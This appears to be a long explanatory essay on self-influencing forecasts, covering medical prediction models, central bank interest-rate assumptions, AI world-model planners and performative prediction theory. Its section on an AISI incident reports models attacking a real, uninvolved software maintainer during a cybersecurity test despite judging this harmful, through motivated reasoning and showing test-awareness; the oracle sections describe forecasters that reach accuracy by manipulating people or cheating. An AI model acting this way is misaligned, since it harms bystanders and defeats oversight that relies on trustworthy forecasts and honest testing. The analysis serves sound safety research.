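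Including the treatment among the model's inputs and switching it on and off can give the wrong numbers. Van Geloven and colleagues show this with PREDICT, a cardiovascular model from New Zealand. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, the model predicts a five-year risk of 15%. If the input is changed to say she does not take the medication, the predicted risk falls to 11%. She should not stop taking it, because the difference probably arises from people on the medication having been in worse health to begin with, in ways that the model does not record.

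Training only on people who had the treatment doesn't solve the problem either, because doctors didn't choose those people at random. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on artificial lung support. All 58 used only patients who had received it, although the stated main aim of 11 was to help decide which new patients should get it.

Reliable predictions under each treatment require better data. One source is a large randomised trial that recorded the patients' characteristics in detail. However, trials often exclude the frailest patients, and many are too small to support predictions for individuals. Participants also drop out or stop taking the drug, which is a problem if the doctor wants to know the effect of taking it for years. The other source is ordinary records, provided that researchers know when each patient started and stopped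 treatment and follow patients from the moment of the treatment decision. The researchers must also have measured everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome, which no amount of data can prove.

Even a good model of this kind leaves out how doctors will react to it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore regard a *cluster randomised trial* as the best test. Researchers give a randomly chosen group of caregivers access to the model, then compare how their patients fare with how the other caregivers' patients fare. This measures the effect of letting caregivers read the forecast, including any effect of misreading it.

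Another reason to forecast the outcome under each action is that even a perfect prediction of the outcome may not show which action to take. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple model in which hidden conditions determine the outcome and each action changes one condition. Suppose a student returns for her second year only if she has enough time to study and has understood the first-year mathematics. Each condition holds for 75% of students, independently of the other. The college can fix the first with financial aid or the second with tutoring, and each costs half of what keeping a student is worth.

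About 44% of students will drop out. Even if the college knew exactly who they were, giving them all financial aid would keep only three in seven, because the rest need tutoring or both tutoring and aid. The aid would cost more than it achieved, so the college's best response to the perfect prediction would be to do nothing. A test that identified only the students who have time but lack the mathematics would predict dropout less accurately, but the college could tutor those students and keep all of them.

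Liu and colleagues prove that, in models of this type, predicting the outcome is the best guide to action at every action cost only if a single action would always produce the good outcome. They make the strong assumption that the decision-maker already knows how the hidden conditions cause the outcome. Without that knowledge, choosing well would presumably be even harder.

Zezulka and Genin give an example where forecasting the outcome of each possible action might settle a political argument. Employment offices use the predicted risk of long-term unemployment to decide who gets a training place. Some officials want to skip the people at highest risk as lost causes, while others want to help them first. In Swiss records, high-risk workers had been less likely to get onto the most effective programmes, although they stood to gain the most from them. Giving them priority narrowed the gap between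 men and women without raising long-term unemployment overall. The forecast of who would stay unemployed included none of this information, and it made the results of past allocations look like facts about the workers.

### Central banks

A central bank both forecasts inflation and sets the interest rate, which affects inflation over the following years. Its economists therefore can't forecast inflation without assuming something about the bank's future policy. Goodhart (2009), in *The Interest Rate Conditioning Assumption*, discusses three possible assumptions: that the rate stays where it is, that it follows the path implied by market prices, or that it follows a path chosen by the bank's policy committee.

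The third is a plan-adopted forecast. The first isn't quite a no-plan forecast, because a bank with an inflation target has a standing policy of raising rates when inflation threatens. Holding the rate constant is more like the driver doing nothing on the motorway. The forecast can still be a useful warning. If it shows inflation overshooting the target at today's rate, the bank has to act, and the forecast will then look wrong.

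Most central banks that published forecasts began by assuming constant interest rates. The dates below come mainly from *Communicating the Future Direction of Policy* (Witmer and Jain, 2026), a Bank of Canada staff paper that compares nine central banks. An earlier discussion paper version of *The Interest rate conditioning assumption* describes older practice in Britain, Sweden and the United States.

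| Central bank | Earlier assumption | More recent practice |
|---|---|---|
| England | Constant rate | Market path since 2004, with a constant-rate forecast alongside |
| Euro area | Constant rate until 2006 | Market path |
| Australia | Usually constant until about 2016 | Market path |
| Japan | Constant rate until 2006 | Each board member's own assumption, guided by market rates and not published |
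| Sweden | Constant rate | Own path, published since 2007 |
| United States | Mostly constant rate | Each policymaker's own rate forecast, published since 2012 |
| New Zealand | | Own path, published since 1997 |
| Norway | | Own path, published since 2005 |
| Canada | | Staff's own path, published after five years |

The change in England was gradual. According to *Tools for endogenous monetary policy analysis*, a Bank of England paper, the Bank had already been publishing forecasts based on the market path for interest rates since May 1998, alongside forecasts that assumed a constant rate.

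Goodhart connects the move to forecasts based on the interest rate path that markets expect with the years 2004 to 2006, when many central banks planned to raise rates at a measured pace. A bank that plans to raise its rate gains little from publishing a forecast that holds the rate constant, because it doesn't expect that future.

The market path has a similar weakness. In a 2024 review of the Bank of England's forecasting, Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, warned that the committee might not intend to follow the path that markets expect. In that case the published forecast is not its best guess about the economy. If the forecast shows inflation still above target at the end, readers who understand this can infer that the bank will probably set rates higher than investors expect. Investors' expectations also depend partly on what the bank publishes, so the forecast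 can change the expectations it is based on.

Publishing the bank's own path avoids the pretence, but the bank must first agree on one. Witmer and Jain explain that the Bank of Canada's Governing Council agrees on today's rate and the economic outlook but not on later rates. Several paths could lead to the same outlook. The public may also mistake a conditional path for a promise. During the pandemic, some observers took the bank's commitment to low rates as unconditional and did not expect the increases that came when inflation rose.

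Sweden's central bank had a better experience. In April 2022 it published a scenario with higher inflation and showed how it might respond, warning that its actual response could differ. By June inflation was close to the scenario, but the bank's new rate path differed from the scenario's, and markets hardly reacted.

### What the record shows

In theory, central bank forecasts should be most accurate when they assume the bank's own interest rate path and least accurate when they assume a constant rate. *The Empirical (Ir)Relevance of the Interest Rate Assumption for Central Bank Forecasts* tested this on forecasts of interest rates, inflation and growth from the Bank of England and the Banco do Brasil, and found hardly any significant differences. Perhaps the rate paths were too similar, or other surprises outweighed the effect of the assumption. The finding concerns accuracy, so the choice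 of assumption may still affect how people read or act on a forecast.

Central banks are also poor at predicting their own behaviour. Bank of Canada staff forecasts from 2000 to 2019 contained some information about changes in the policy rate over the next six months, but very little about later changes. Witmer and Jain report similar findings for other central banks, professional forecasters and markets. In January 2015 the Governing Council cut the rate, although the staff projection did not include a cut.

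Witmer and Jain don't find this surprising. When shocks hit, the bank changes its rate to keep inflation near the target, so the shocks affect the rate more than they affect the medium-term inflation forecast. The bank's rule for setting the rate is steadier than any list of future rates it could publish.

As of May 2026, central banks still differed in how they treated their own future interest rates. Of the nine banks in Witmer and Jain's comparison, four published their policymakers' own view of future rates, three used market expectations, and Canada and Japan published no current path. Central Banking's *Most key projection models capture policy rates* (2026) reports a wider survey, in which 61.3% of central bank economics departments included the policy rate in their main forecasting models, but only three of those departments published the resulting forecast. Central banks evidently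 use forecasts that assume their own plans much more often than they publish them.

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas explained why such forecasts are difficult to estimate from past data, an argument now known as the *Lucas critique*. Suppose unemployment used to fall whenever inflation was unexpectedly high, because prices rose before wages did and hiring became cheaper for firms. A government that sees this pattern might decide to keep inflation permanently high. Workers would then expect it and ask for higher wages in advance, and the extra jobs would disappear. The old pattern depended on what people expected under the old policy, so it cannot predict the results of a new one. Lucas concluded that economists need models of how people make decisions and form expectations, which should remain more accurate when the policy changes. The critique applies even to good experiments, since a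 trial may correctly measure what happens when a bank surprises people once and still mislead a bank that plans to do the same thing every year.

### From patients and interest rates to plans

The asthma problem applies to any planner that learns from records. Suppose the town's water engineers have always diverted water to the hospital on the hill during droughts. The records will show that the hospital rarely loses pressure, and the planner's no-plan forecast that this will continue would be correct, just as the pneumonia model's predictions were. But a planner that doesn't account for the diversions may suggest sending the engineers where they seem more needed.

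The calibration result has a parallel for AI planners too. If the town carries out a plan and the no-plan forecast of dry taps still comes true, the plan has probably done nothing about dry taps. A developer who grades a planner by comparing its no-plan forecasts with what happens after people follow its advice would therefore reward useless plans. As with the navigation app, the developer needs to grade the no-plan forecast on days when nobody saw it, and judge the plan by what happens to people.

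Hospitals are much better placed to run such tests because they see thousands of patients who face the same few choices. Researchers can give the model to some doctors and withhold it from others. A bank supervisor with one failing bank cannot do that. A planner may also propose something that nobody has tried, so there are no records of the outcome with the plan and perhaps only a few without it. The forecast then has to come from an understanding of how the pipes work or how the depositors behave, and the medical literature on learning from patient records offers less help.

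In the hospital cases, the models were also fully trained before anyone used them. The harm came from the rule doctors used to act on the predictions, and training did not reward the models for making their predictions come true. Developers who keep training a planner on the results of its own advice could add that incentive to the problems above.

The central banks' record is somewhat reassuring about accuracy, but I would not rely on it much for AI planners. The banks compared paths for a single interest rate, while a planner might compare options as different as closing a bank and rescuing it. A central bank also controls the policy it forecasts, whereas a planner that advises other people has to predict whether they will follow the advice.

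A central bank that publishes a fixed path for its interest rate will usually depart from it, because it has to respond to events. The same is true of anyone carrying out a long plan. A forecast that assumes people will adopt the plan and follow every step, even after it has started to go wrong, is therefore unlikely to come true. The planner should forecast what would happen if people adopted the plan and revised it along the way, and should tell its users which revisions it has assumed.

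## What do today's AI planners assume when they forecast?

Many AI agents now forecast with a *world model*, a learned program that predicts the next state from the current state and a proposed action. The agent proposes several actions, runs each one through the world model, scores the predicted results and carries out the action with the best score. Then it observes the actual result and starts again. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of language-model agents, calls the first three steps "propose–simulate–score".

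This is close to the program that Karnofsky sketched in 2011, but without its ambiguity about the action. A world model's input is an action, such as "the gripper moves left" or "the agent clicks this link", and never the event of showing somebody a plan for that action. Its output is therefore a narrow kind of plan-adopted forecast, which assumes that the action happens but leaves out any effect of people reading about it. Planners differ in what they assume will happen after that action.

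### Robots

*World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) describes a robot arm that plans by generating video. A vision-language model, which handles images as well as text, proposes a movement. The world model then generates a short video of what the arm and the objects would do if the arm made that movement, which the vision-language model uses to correct it. In one test, the video showed a can about to hit the rim of a basket, so the planner raised the gripper. After this correction, the planner tests nearby positions the same way and picks the best.

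So far the forecast is conditional only on the next movement. That isn't enough for grasping a mug, because two positions near the handle can look equally good until the gripper closes. The planner can therefore extend each video with what the robot's trained grasping routine would do from there. The forecast is then conditional on both the movement and the robot's later choices.

Zhang and colleagues compared this planner with one that used the same vision-language model and grasping routine but acted without imagining anything first.

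| Tasks | Success without imagined video | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Two familiar tasks in a row (simulated) | 42% | 72% |
| Familiar objects in new places (simulated) | 38% | 82% |
| New tasks (simulated) | 40% | 78% |
| New tasks (real robot, 40 trials) | 10% | 65% |

In a more common design, the planner forecasts the results of several actions in a row. The robot carries out only the first, looks again and makes a new plan. Each forecast assumes that the robot will complete the whole sequence, although it will probably change the later steps. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, used a world model to make such forecasts and choose among eight action sequences proposed by a trained robot policy. The success rate on sixteen simulated tasks rose from 65% to 77%. With an untrained model, the robot did worse than with the policy alone,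 so the gain came from the predictions. On tasks with new objects or motions, the success rate stayed near zero with or without the world model, which could not help when all eight proposals were bad.

### Language-model agents

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) introduced WebDreamer, an early web-browsing agent of this type. For each candidate click, a language model describes how the page would change, generates a possible next action, and describes the result of that action. The forecast assumes that the agent makes the click and then takes the guessed action.

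A newer agent, SR²AM, writes its forecasts into its reasoning. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (Deng, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan as a sequence of the current situation, an action, the situation expected after it, the next action, and so on. This forecast is conditional on the whole written plan. At every turn the agent decides whether to keep the plan, replace it or act without one, but the forecast doesn't account for the possibility that the agent will replace or drop the plan.

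The 30-billion-parameter version of SR²AM performed about as well overall as systems with 685 billion to a trillion parameters, and used 26% to 95% fewer reasoning tokens than competing agents of its own size. It also had its own training, so these figures don't isolate what the forecasts contributed. The "predictions" it learned from were written with hindsight, because another language model added the plans to recordings of finished attempts and had access to each full recording.

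*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) shows more clearly how a forecast can change an action. An agent had to repair a mail server. Before training in prediction, it expected the server to route a message before checking the recipient, so it changed the wrong setting and ran out of time. After training, it correctly predicted that the server would reject unknown recipients before routing the message, and it fixed the list of recipients instead. Across a set of such command-line tasks, the training raised its prediction accuracy from 69.9% to 78.3%.

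### How far ahead the forecasts reach

WebDreamer's results got worse as it simulated more steps, and SR²AM cut the web-browsing plans in its training data to two steps because browsing is so uncertain. Errors accumulate because each prediction starts from the last one, but Alrasheed and colleagues found that this was only part of the problem.

They tested whether a world model that predicted five steps ahead could rank an expert's next actions above at least 90 of 100 random alternatives. It did so reliably when the target was five to ten steps away, but the tasks took 16 to 53 steps. Making the predictor 81 times larger did not help. They then replaced it with the simulator, which predicts perfectly, and success still fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five steps away to twenty.

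The weak point was the score, which measured how close the imagined states came to the target. A robot may have to move away from the target first, for example to get its gripper into position, so after five steps a good plan can score no better than a bad one. The robot succeeded in 30% of full task attempts with five imagined steps. Imagining as far as the goal raised this to 47% with the same amount of computation, and giving the robot nearby intermediate targets from an expert's demonstration raised it to 76%. A planner that received no real-world observations after the first succeeded in 23% of attempts.

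The same limit hides delayed harm, however accurate the predictor is. For example, the agent could leave a door open, and the wind could later knock over a vase.

### Other people

The robots in these tests were alone with their objects, and a mail server follows fixed rules. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, tested what happens when other people act too. They used records of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write orders for their armies in secret and then carry them out at the same time. The chance of a next board O, given the history H and the agent's own orders A, is

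P(O | H, A) = Σ P(B | H, A) × P(O | H, A, B),

where the sum runs over everything the other players might order, B. The second factor is the rules of the game. The first is a forecast of other people.

Ni and colleagues tested language models with and without the other players' orders. These results are for an eight-billion-parameter model they had trained on the game records.

| Test | Given everyone's orders | Given only the agent's orders |
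|---|---|---|
| Predicts the whole next board correctly | 65.1% | 20.8% |
| The same, in rounds where armies move and fight | 30.8% | 1.8% |
| Score for placing individual units after five rounds (out of 100) | 94.1 | 55.4 |
| Predicts a change when different orders would have changed nothing | 29.4% | 59.6% |

The model had learned the rules fairly well but the other players' behaviour badly. Larger models did little better, and asking this model to also predict that behaviour raised the figure only from 20.8% to 22.9%. The gap was much smaller in a second test, on trades from the prediction market Polymarket, because a large order moves the price by itself.

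In Diplomacy, the gap made the forecasts too optimistic. Agents that planned inside a trained model without the other players' orders won more often in the model than in the real game, and their plans did poorly when the researchers replayed them under the real rules. Giving an agent more candidate orders raised the model's predicted gain for the order it chose but hardly raised the actual gain, because the agent was picking the orders that the model overrated most. Robot world models can also be too optimistic. In an example from *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model shows a robot picking up a piece of fruit that the real robot failed to grasp.

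Even this is easier than forecasting how people react to a plan. The Diplomacy records came from games without negotiation, so nobody saw an opponent's orders before writing their own. A council that announces water rationing has to predict what people will do after reading the plan, and none of the planners described here has a separate model of people who have read it.

### Subtracting one forecast from another

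A planner that can forecast the result of any action can also subtract one action's forecast from another's. The difference is called an *action contrast*. If one action is doing nothing, the contrast is the same subtraction that showed the rationing plan adding five points to the hospital's risk. What counts as doing nothing then matters as much as it did for side-effect penalties.

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026), which appeared in November, examines what contrasts between any two actions can tell us. Let μ(z, a) be the world model's average prediction when the agent takes action a in state z. Before acting, μ(z, a′) − μ(z, a) estimates the average difference between the two actions. After acting, one can ask a harder question, which is what a′ would have done on this particular occasion. The paper's answer is to add the contrast to what actually happened:

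estimated outcome under a′ = observed outcome + μ(z, a′) − μ(z, a).

Suppose a world model predicts that a boat will travel ten metres in whichever direction it heads. The boat heads east and ends up ten metres east and three metres south of its starting point because of an unseen current. To estimate where it would have ended up if it had headed north, the formula applies the same three-metre push south to the predicted ten metres north, which puts the boat seven metres north of its starting point.

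The paper proves that a world model can't be used to answer this second question from ordinary data alone, because each event shows the result of only one action. Suppose the outcome under action a is a number U drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The outcome under a′ could be either U or 1 − U. Both possibilities produce the same data, but if the outcome under a was 0.9, the outcome under a′ would have been 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

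The formula therefore depends on assumptions, and the paper lists seven. The first two are also needed for the simpler contrast before acting. As with medical records, whoever chose the actions in the training data must have used only information that the model has, apart from random variation. A skipper who feels the current and steers against it breaks this rule. The data must also include both actions in similar situations, which rules out a town that has followed its planner every summer. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) gives the same two conditions for using a model of logged behaviour to compare actions. A model that fails them may still imitate the behaviour well. (Whether a planner should treat its own action as evidence at all is a separate problem.)

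The other five conditions concern the hindsight formula:

- The hidden disturbance must push separately from the action, as a current does.
- Nothing may collide or hit a limit during the step.
- The step must be short.
- The model's observations must contain enough information to determine how the system responds to the action.
- The quantities it predicts must register the disturbance clearly.

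When the conditions hold, the share of the disturbance's effect that the formula leaves unexplained shrinks roughly with the square of the step's length. On four simulators, the correction raised the share of variation explained in the true alternative outcomes from 38–46% to 86–96%, without changing the world models. In 35–69% of cases, it also found an action that would have reached the goal, compared with 14–23% for a planner that had a perfect simulator but didn't know the actual outcome.

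The formula can also make a prediction worse. Suppose there is no current, but a worn motor takes the boat seven metres east instead of ten. The formula then predicts that the boat would have ended up ten metres north and three metres west if it had headed north. It would really have ended up seven metres north, because the wear scales down the effect of the action rather than adding a separate push.

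People's reactions to a plan are more like the worn motor than the current. The townspeople's nervousness has little effect on water use if the council announces nothing, but a large effect if it announces rationing. So if a summer passes calmly without an announcement, the council learns almost nothing about how much water people would have hoarded had it announced rationing.

With a good simulator, a planner can avoid some of these assumptions. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) studies a language model that sets up a mobile phone network on an operator's instructions. To estimate what a different instruction would have done, the paper's method infers the hidden conditions of the original run, lets the language model choose its action again and simulates the result, so the forecast includes the agent's changed choice. The method's average error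 for data speeds was 0.15, compared with 0.28 for running the system again under new random conditions.

A predictor can also understate the differences between actions. In one simple two-dimensional simulation, *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (2026) found that a predictor shrank these differences even when they were visible in its data. A planner with this fault would understate both the good and the harm its plan does, though the experiment did not test any decisions.

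### Foreseeing a harm without weighing it

All these planners depend on the scoring step to turn a forecast into a choice. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests how badly that step can fail. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software maintainer who was not involved in it. AISI published its findings in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*.

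Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the scenario in a simulation and added to the model's notes as many as sixteen pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. After about four, the model usually answered, when asked separately, that an attack would do harm and was out of bounds. It still attacked in every run they observed, even with all sixteen. Of the seven models they tested, six often attacked in situations where those models had answered, when asked, that doing so would harm real people.

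One explanation is that the models never made the forecast while working. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Another is that the task distorted the forecast. Mythos 5 often concluded from poor evidence that the maintainer was simulated, and all the clearly invalid arguments the researchers identified supported that conclusion. They call this "motivated reasoning". Anthropic found similarly biased reasoning in separate incidents of its own, along with what it called recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

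The evidence comes from simulated cybersecurity tasks and relies heavily on what the models wrote about themselves. The gap between the models' answers and their behaviour also depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap. A later model, Opus 5.5, did not attack in the replays, but it also showed more signs of recognising a test, which makes that result hard to interpret.

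Even if a planner accurately answers the question "would this plan hurt anyone?", a developer can't assume that it used that answer to choose the plan. The developer has to check how the planner chooses plans.

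## How does a forecast that counts its own influence go wrong?

A planner that predicts what will happen once people have read its forecast has to solve an equation with the forecast on both sides:

p = P(outcome | the planner announces p).

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner draw a kind of graph with forecasts on the horizontal axis and the resulting outcomes on the vertical axis. A forecast is self-consistent wherever the curve of people's reactions meets the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast.

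The number of meeting points depends on how people react to the forecast. If they work against it, as drivers do when they avoid a road the app predicts will be busy, the curve slopes downwards, and an unbroken downward curve crosses the diagonal exactly once. If people act in line with the forecast, the curve slopes upwards and may cross several times. The newspaper's forecast of a bank run was correct at 10%, 60% and 90%. The curve can also jump over the diagonal without touching it, for example when someone acts only if the forecast passes a threshold.

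Suppose a school tutors every student whose forecast chance of graduating is below 70%. One group of students graduates 85% of the time with tutoring and 60% without it. If the forecast for a student in this group is below 70%, the student gets a tutor and the true chance is 85%. If the forecast is 70% or more, the student gets no tutor and the true chance is 60%, so no forecast can be correct.

### Does a correct forecast exist?

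In 1928 Morgenstern claimed that a published economic forecast must invalidate itself. This holds for the school but not for the navigation app, which can announce twenty minutes and be right. The replies of 1954 explain the difference. Grunberg and Modigliani wrote about prices, and Simon wrote about election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or the one behind (an underdog effect). Their proofs assume that a small change in the forecast causes only a small change in the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that, when the forecast is a single number, the argument is just the intermediate value theorem from calculus.

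The proofs give no method for finding the forecast, and they don't cover thresholds, which schools often use to decide who gets extra attention. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) fills both gaps by letting the forecaster randomise. At the school, the model could give three students in five a forecast of 70% and the other two a forecast slightly under 70%. The first group graduates 60% of the time and the second 85%, for an average of 70%. Anyone who rounds the forecasts to the nearest percentage point will find that 70% of the students with a 70% forecast graduated.

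Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always do this efficiently, however abruptly people react. The proof uses algorithms that stay calibrated even when an opponent picks each outcome after seeing the forecast, which is at least as hard as handling people's reactions. One such algorithm adds up its past errors, giving more weight to those from forecasts similar to the one it is considering, and outputs the forecast at which the total is zero. After running such an algorithm for n rounds, the forecaster handles each new case with a rule drawn at random from those rounds, and the remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

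The theorem assumes that each person's outcome depends only on that person's characteristics and forecast. This is true of the school if it has enough tutors, but not of the road, where a driver's trip also depends on the forecasts the app gave other drivers.

I don't find the result very comforting, because none of the students at the school had a 70% chance of graduating, and the model's coin toss decided which of them got a tutor. Perdomo also shows that a calibrated forecast of this kind can be as uninformative as possible. In his example, the event's true probability is always one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster that hovers around 50% is calibrated, but its average squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. Announcing 0% would make the event happen only 1% of the time and reduce the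 error to 0.01.

### Several correct forecasts

When the curve crosses the diagonal several times, whoever picks the forecast also picks how likely the event is. The newspaper could forecast a 10% or a 90% chance of a bank run, and its readers' reactions would make either forecast accurate, so accuracy alone can't determine which one to publish.

The correct forecasts also differ in whether repeated corrections return to them after a small error. With the response function of Oesterheld and colleagues, announcing 50% leads to a true chance of 47.6%, and announcing 70% leads to 71.8%, so repeated corrections move away from 60%. Near 10% and 90%, changing the announced forecast changes the true chance by a smaller amount, so repeated corrections shrink the error.

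In an extreme example from Viliam Bur, which Yudkowsky borrowed for his reply to Karnofsky, a forecast of death comes true because it makes the patient despair. Suppose that a forecast of a 20% chance of dying would also have been correct, because a hopeful patient accepts treatment. Under the quadratic rule, a correct forecast of 20% earns an expected score of 0.68, and a correct forecast of near-certain death earns almost 1. A correct forecast of near-certain recovery would score just as well, because the rule rewards certainty whatever the outcome. A forecaster that maximizes its score would therefore cause the patient's death if despair were the easiest way to make the outcome nearly certain.

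If several forecasts would each prove correct once their own influence is counted, a planner could choose the one with the best consequences. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, report Khosrowi's objection that letting values shape a model in this way can damage its credibility. He also objects to trying to cancel the forecast's influence, because that may lose real benefits. Alternatively, the planner could list every self-consistent forecast and let people choose.

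### Armstrong's four oracles

Armstrong, who had raised the possibility of a seductive plan in 2012, later simulated four oracles in a world that reacts to them. In each round, an oracle announces a number x between −5 and 5. The world then produces a random number y, whose average depends on x. The oracle's loss is (x − y)², so its expected loss is the squared gap between x and the average y, plus the variance of y.

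Armstrong drew the curve of average outcomes so that it meets the diagonal at −2 and at 4. Outcomes vary less at −2, where the standard deviation is 1, than at 4, where it is 4. He also added a "cheating" answer at 2.5, which stands for hacking the system or tricking the humans and gives perfect accuracy. He ran each of the first two oracles in the table 1,000 times, with 10,000 rounds per run. The last figure in the table follows from his curve.

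| How the oracle picks its number | Where it ends up | Expected loss when people see the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Announces the average of all past outcomes, ignoring its own influence | 4 in 69.3% of runs, −5 in 30.7% | 16 at 4, 9 at −5 |
| Tries each of 11 whole numbers, then keeps the best | −2 in 50.3% of runs, −3 in 49.7% | 1 |
| Tries each of 101 numbers a tenth apart, then keeps the best | The cheating answer, 2.5 | 0 |
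| Averages only the outcomes from rounds in which a zero replaced its answer | 1 | 2 |

The oracle that ignores its influence does worst. When it announces a forecast below −2, the outcome is lower still, so the average keeps falling until it hits the limit at −5. Above −2, the average climbs to 4. Of the possible starting points, 30% lie below −2, which closely matches the 30.7% of runs that got stuck. The oracle's loss was also higher after it had settled than in the early rounds, so its forecasts got worse with experience.

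The oracle with 11 answers does much better, but only −2 is self-consistent. At −3 the outcome is −4 with no random variation, so the oracle is always wrong by one and has the same loss as at −2. It is about equally likely to choose either. With 101 answers to try, the oracle finds −2.5, which is still slightly wrong but has a loss of only 0.25. It also finds the cheating answer and from then on announces only that.

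The cheating answer is also a self-consistent forecast, since its loss is zero only if the outcome always matches the announcement. A developer who tests the oracle by checking whether its published forecasts come true would therefore rate the cheating oracle as perfect. Armstrong built the cheating answer into the simulation, so the results don't measure how often real systems would find one. They show that letting an oracle search more answers, which improves its accuracy, also makes it more likely to find a cheat if there is one.

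The fourth oracle correctly predicts that the average outcome will be 1 if people see a zero instead of its answer. If people see its answer of 1, the average outcome is 2. The oracle gains nothing by giving the cheating answer of 2.5, because people don't see its answer in the scored rounds.

### Stable and optimal forecasts

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave names to two different goals that a forecaster in a reactive world might pursue. As before, D(θ) is the data that appear once people respond to model θ. A model θ* is *performatively stable* if no other model fits the data that θ* itself produces any better:

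θ* minimises Risk(θ, D(θ*)) over all θ.

A model is *performatively optimal* if its error on its own data is the lowest that any model could get on its own data:

θ* minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)) over all θ.

The first definition holds the world fixed while comparing models, and the second lets the world change with each of them.

Their example is a biased coin whose bias moves with the forecast. It is easier to picture as a bank with two equally common kinds of borrower, risky and safe. If the forecasts have no influence, risky borrowers default with probability ½ + μ and safe ones with probability ½ − μ. The model announces ½ + θ for the risky and ½ − θ for the safe. The bank charges more interest to borrowers with a bad forecast, which pushes the true probabilities further apart, to ½ ± (μ + εθ). The average squared error of the announcements works out at

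¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

This is lowest at the optimal forecast, θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). The stable forecast must equal the outcome it causes, so θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε). With μ and ε both set at 0.2, the results for the risky borrowers are as follows.

| Forecast | Announced risk of default | Risk that results | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct if it had no influence | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
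| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal forecast overstates the risk of default by almost seven points but still has the lowest error, because the exaggeration pushes more risky borrowers into default and makes the group easier to predict. A bank that chose a model only for the lowest error after release would get one with less truthful forecasts that does more harm than the stable model.

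Oesterheld and colleagues found that, under mild assumptions about how the world reacts, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never self-consistent unless it lies at the edge of the possible range. This holds even in worlds with only one self-consistent forecast. They also simulated random worlds with five possible outcomes. In the 948 that their program could solve in time, the best-scoring forecast was an average distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities, with the middle half of cases between about 0.04 and 0.14.

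Changing the scoring rule helps only a little. For yes-or-no questions, some proper rules bring the best-scoring report as close to self-consistency as one likes, provided the world's reactions have a known limit. But these rules must penalize the same mistake far more heavily at some probabilities than at others, by a factor that grows exponentially with the precision required. They also still favour either the highest or the lowest self-consistent forecast. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee such precision.

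Stability is easier to check than optimality. A developer can collect data after release, retrain, and see whether the model changes. To confirm that a model is optimal, she would have to know how the world would respond to every other model she could have released. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, stresses this difference and notes that in general neither property implies the other. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it produces never contradict it.

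### Finding a stable forecast

The natural way to look for a stable model is to retrain repeatedly on the data the last model produced. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that this works if ρ = Lβ/α is below 1, where L measures how far the data move when the model changes, β how strongly the training signal responds to that movement, and α how sharply the error rises as a model moves away from its best setting. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most ρ. Stable and optimal models are also close together when the world reacts weakly enough.

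The navigation app is exactly on the boundary. If the company starts by announcing 10 minutes and then always announces the time it measured the day before, the forecasts alternate between 10 and 30 and never reach 20. If only 80 drivers, instead of 100, turned off for each minute they expected to save, ρ would be 0.8 and the announcements would run 10, 26, 13, 23 and so on, approaching about 19.

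The company could escape the original cycle by averaging ten and thirty, but a way out is much harder to find when many forecasts affect one another. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that once ρ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Computer scientists knew of no efficient algorithm for that problem when the paper appeared in January 2026. The paper does give an efficient algorithm for finding a stable model when ρ is extremely close to 1, and how close it must be depends on the precision required.

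They also proved, without relying on any unproved conjecture, that a developer who can learn about the world only by releasing a model, retraining and looking at the result will, in the worst case, need a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Perdomo's efficient method is consistent with this limit because it lets the forecaster randomise and assumes that one person's forecast doesn't affect another person's outcome.

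Theorists have settled a good deal since 2020. A forecaster can get calibrated randomised forecasts with little computation when people's outcomes are separate. It can find a stable model by retraining when people react weakly to its forecasts, but may be unable to find one in any reasonable time when they react strongly. A calibrated or stable forecast is not necessarily a good one, however, and there is little evidence from practice. Kehrenberg and colleagues knew of no real-world dataset that records how people respond to a range of released models. Most experiments add an invented reaction to an ordinary dataset.

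### Learners that change their own data

A forecaster that could lower its error by changing the world may never learn to do so. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built small tests to find out which training methods lead a learner to do this.

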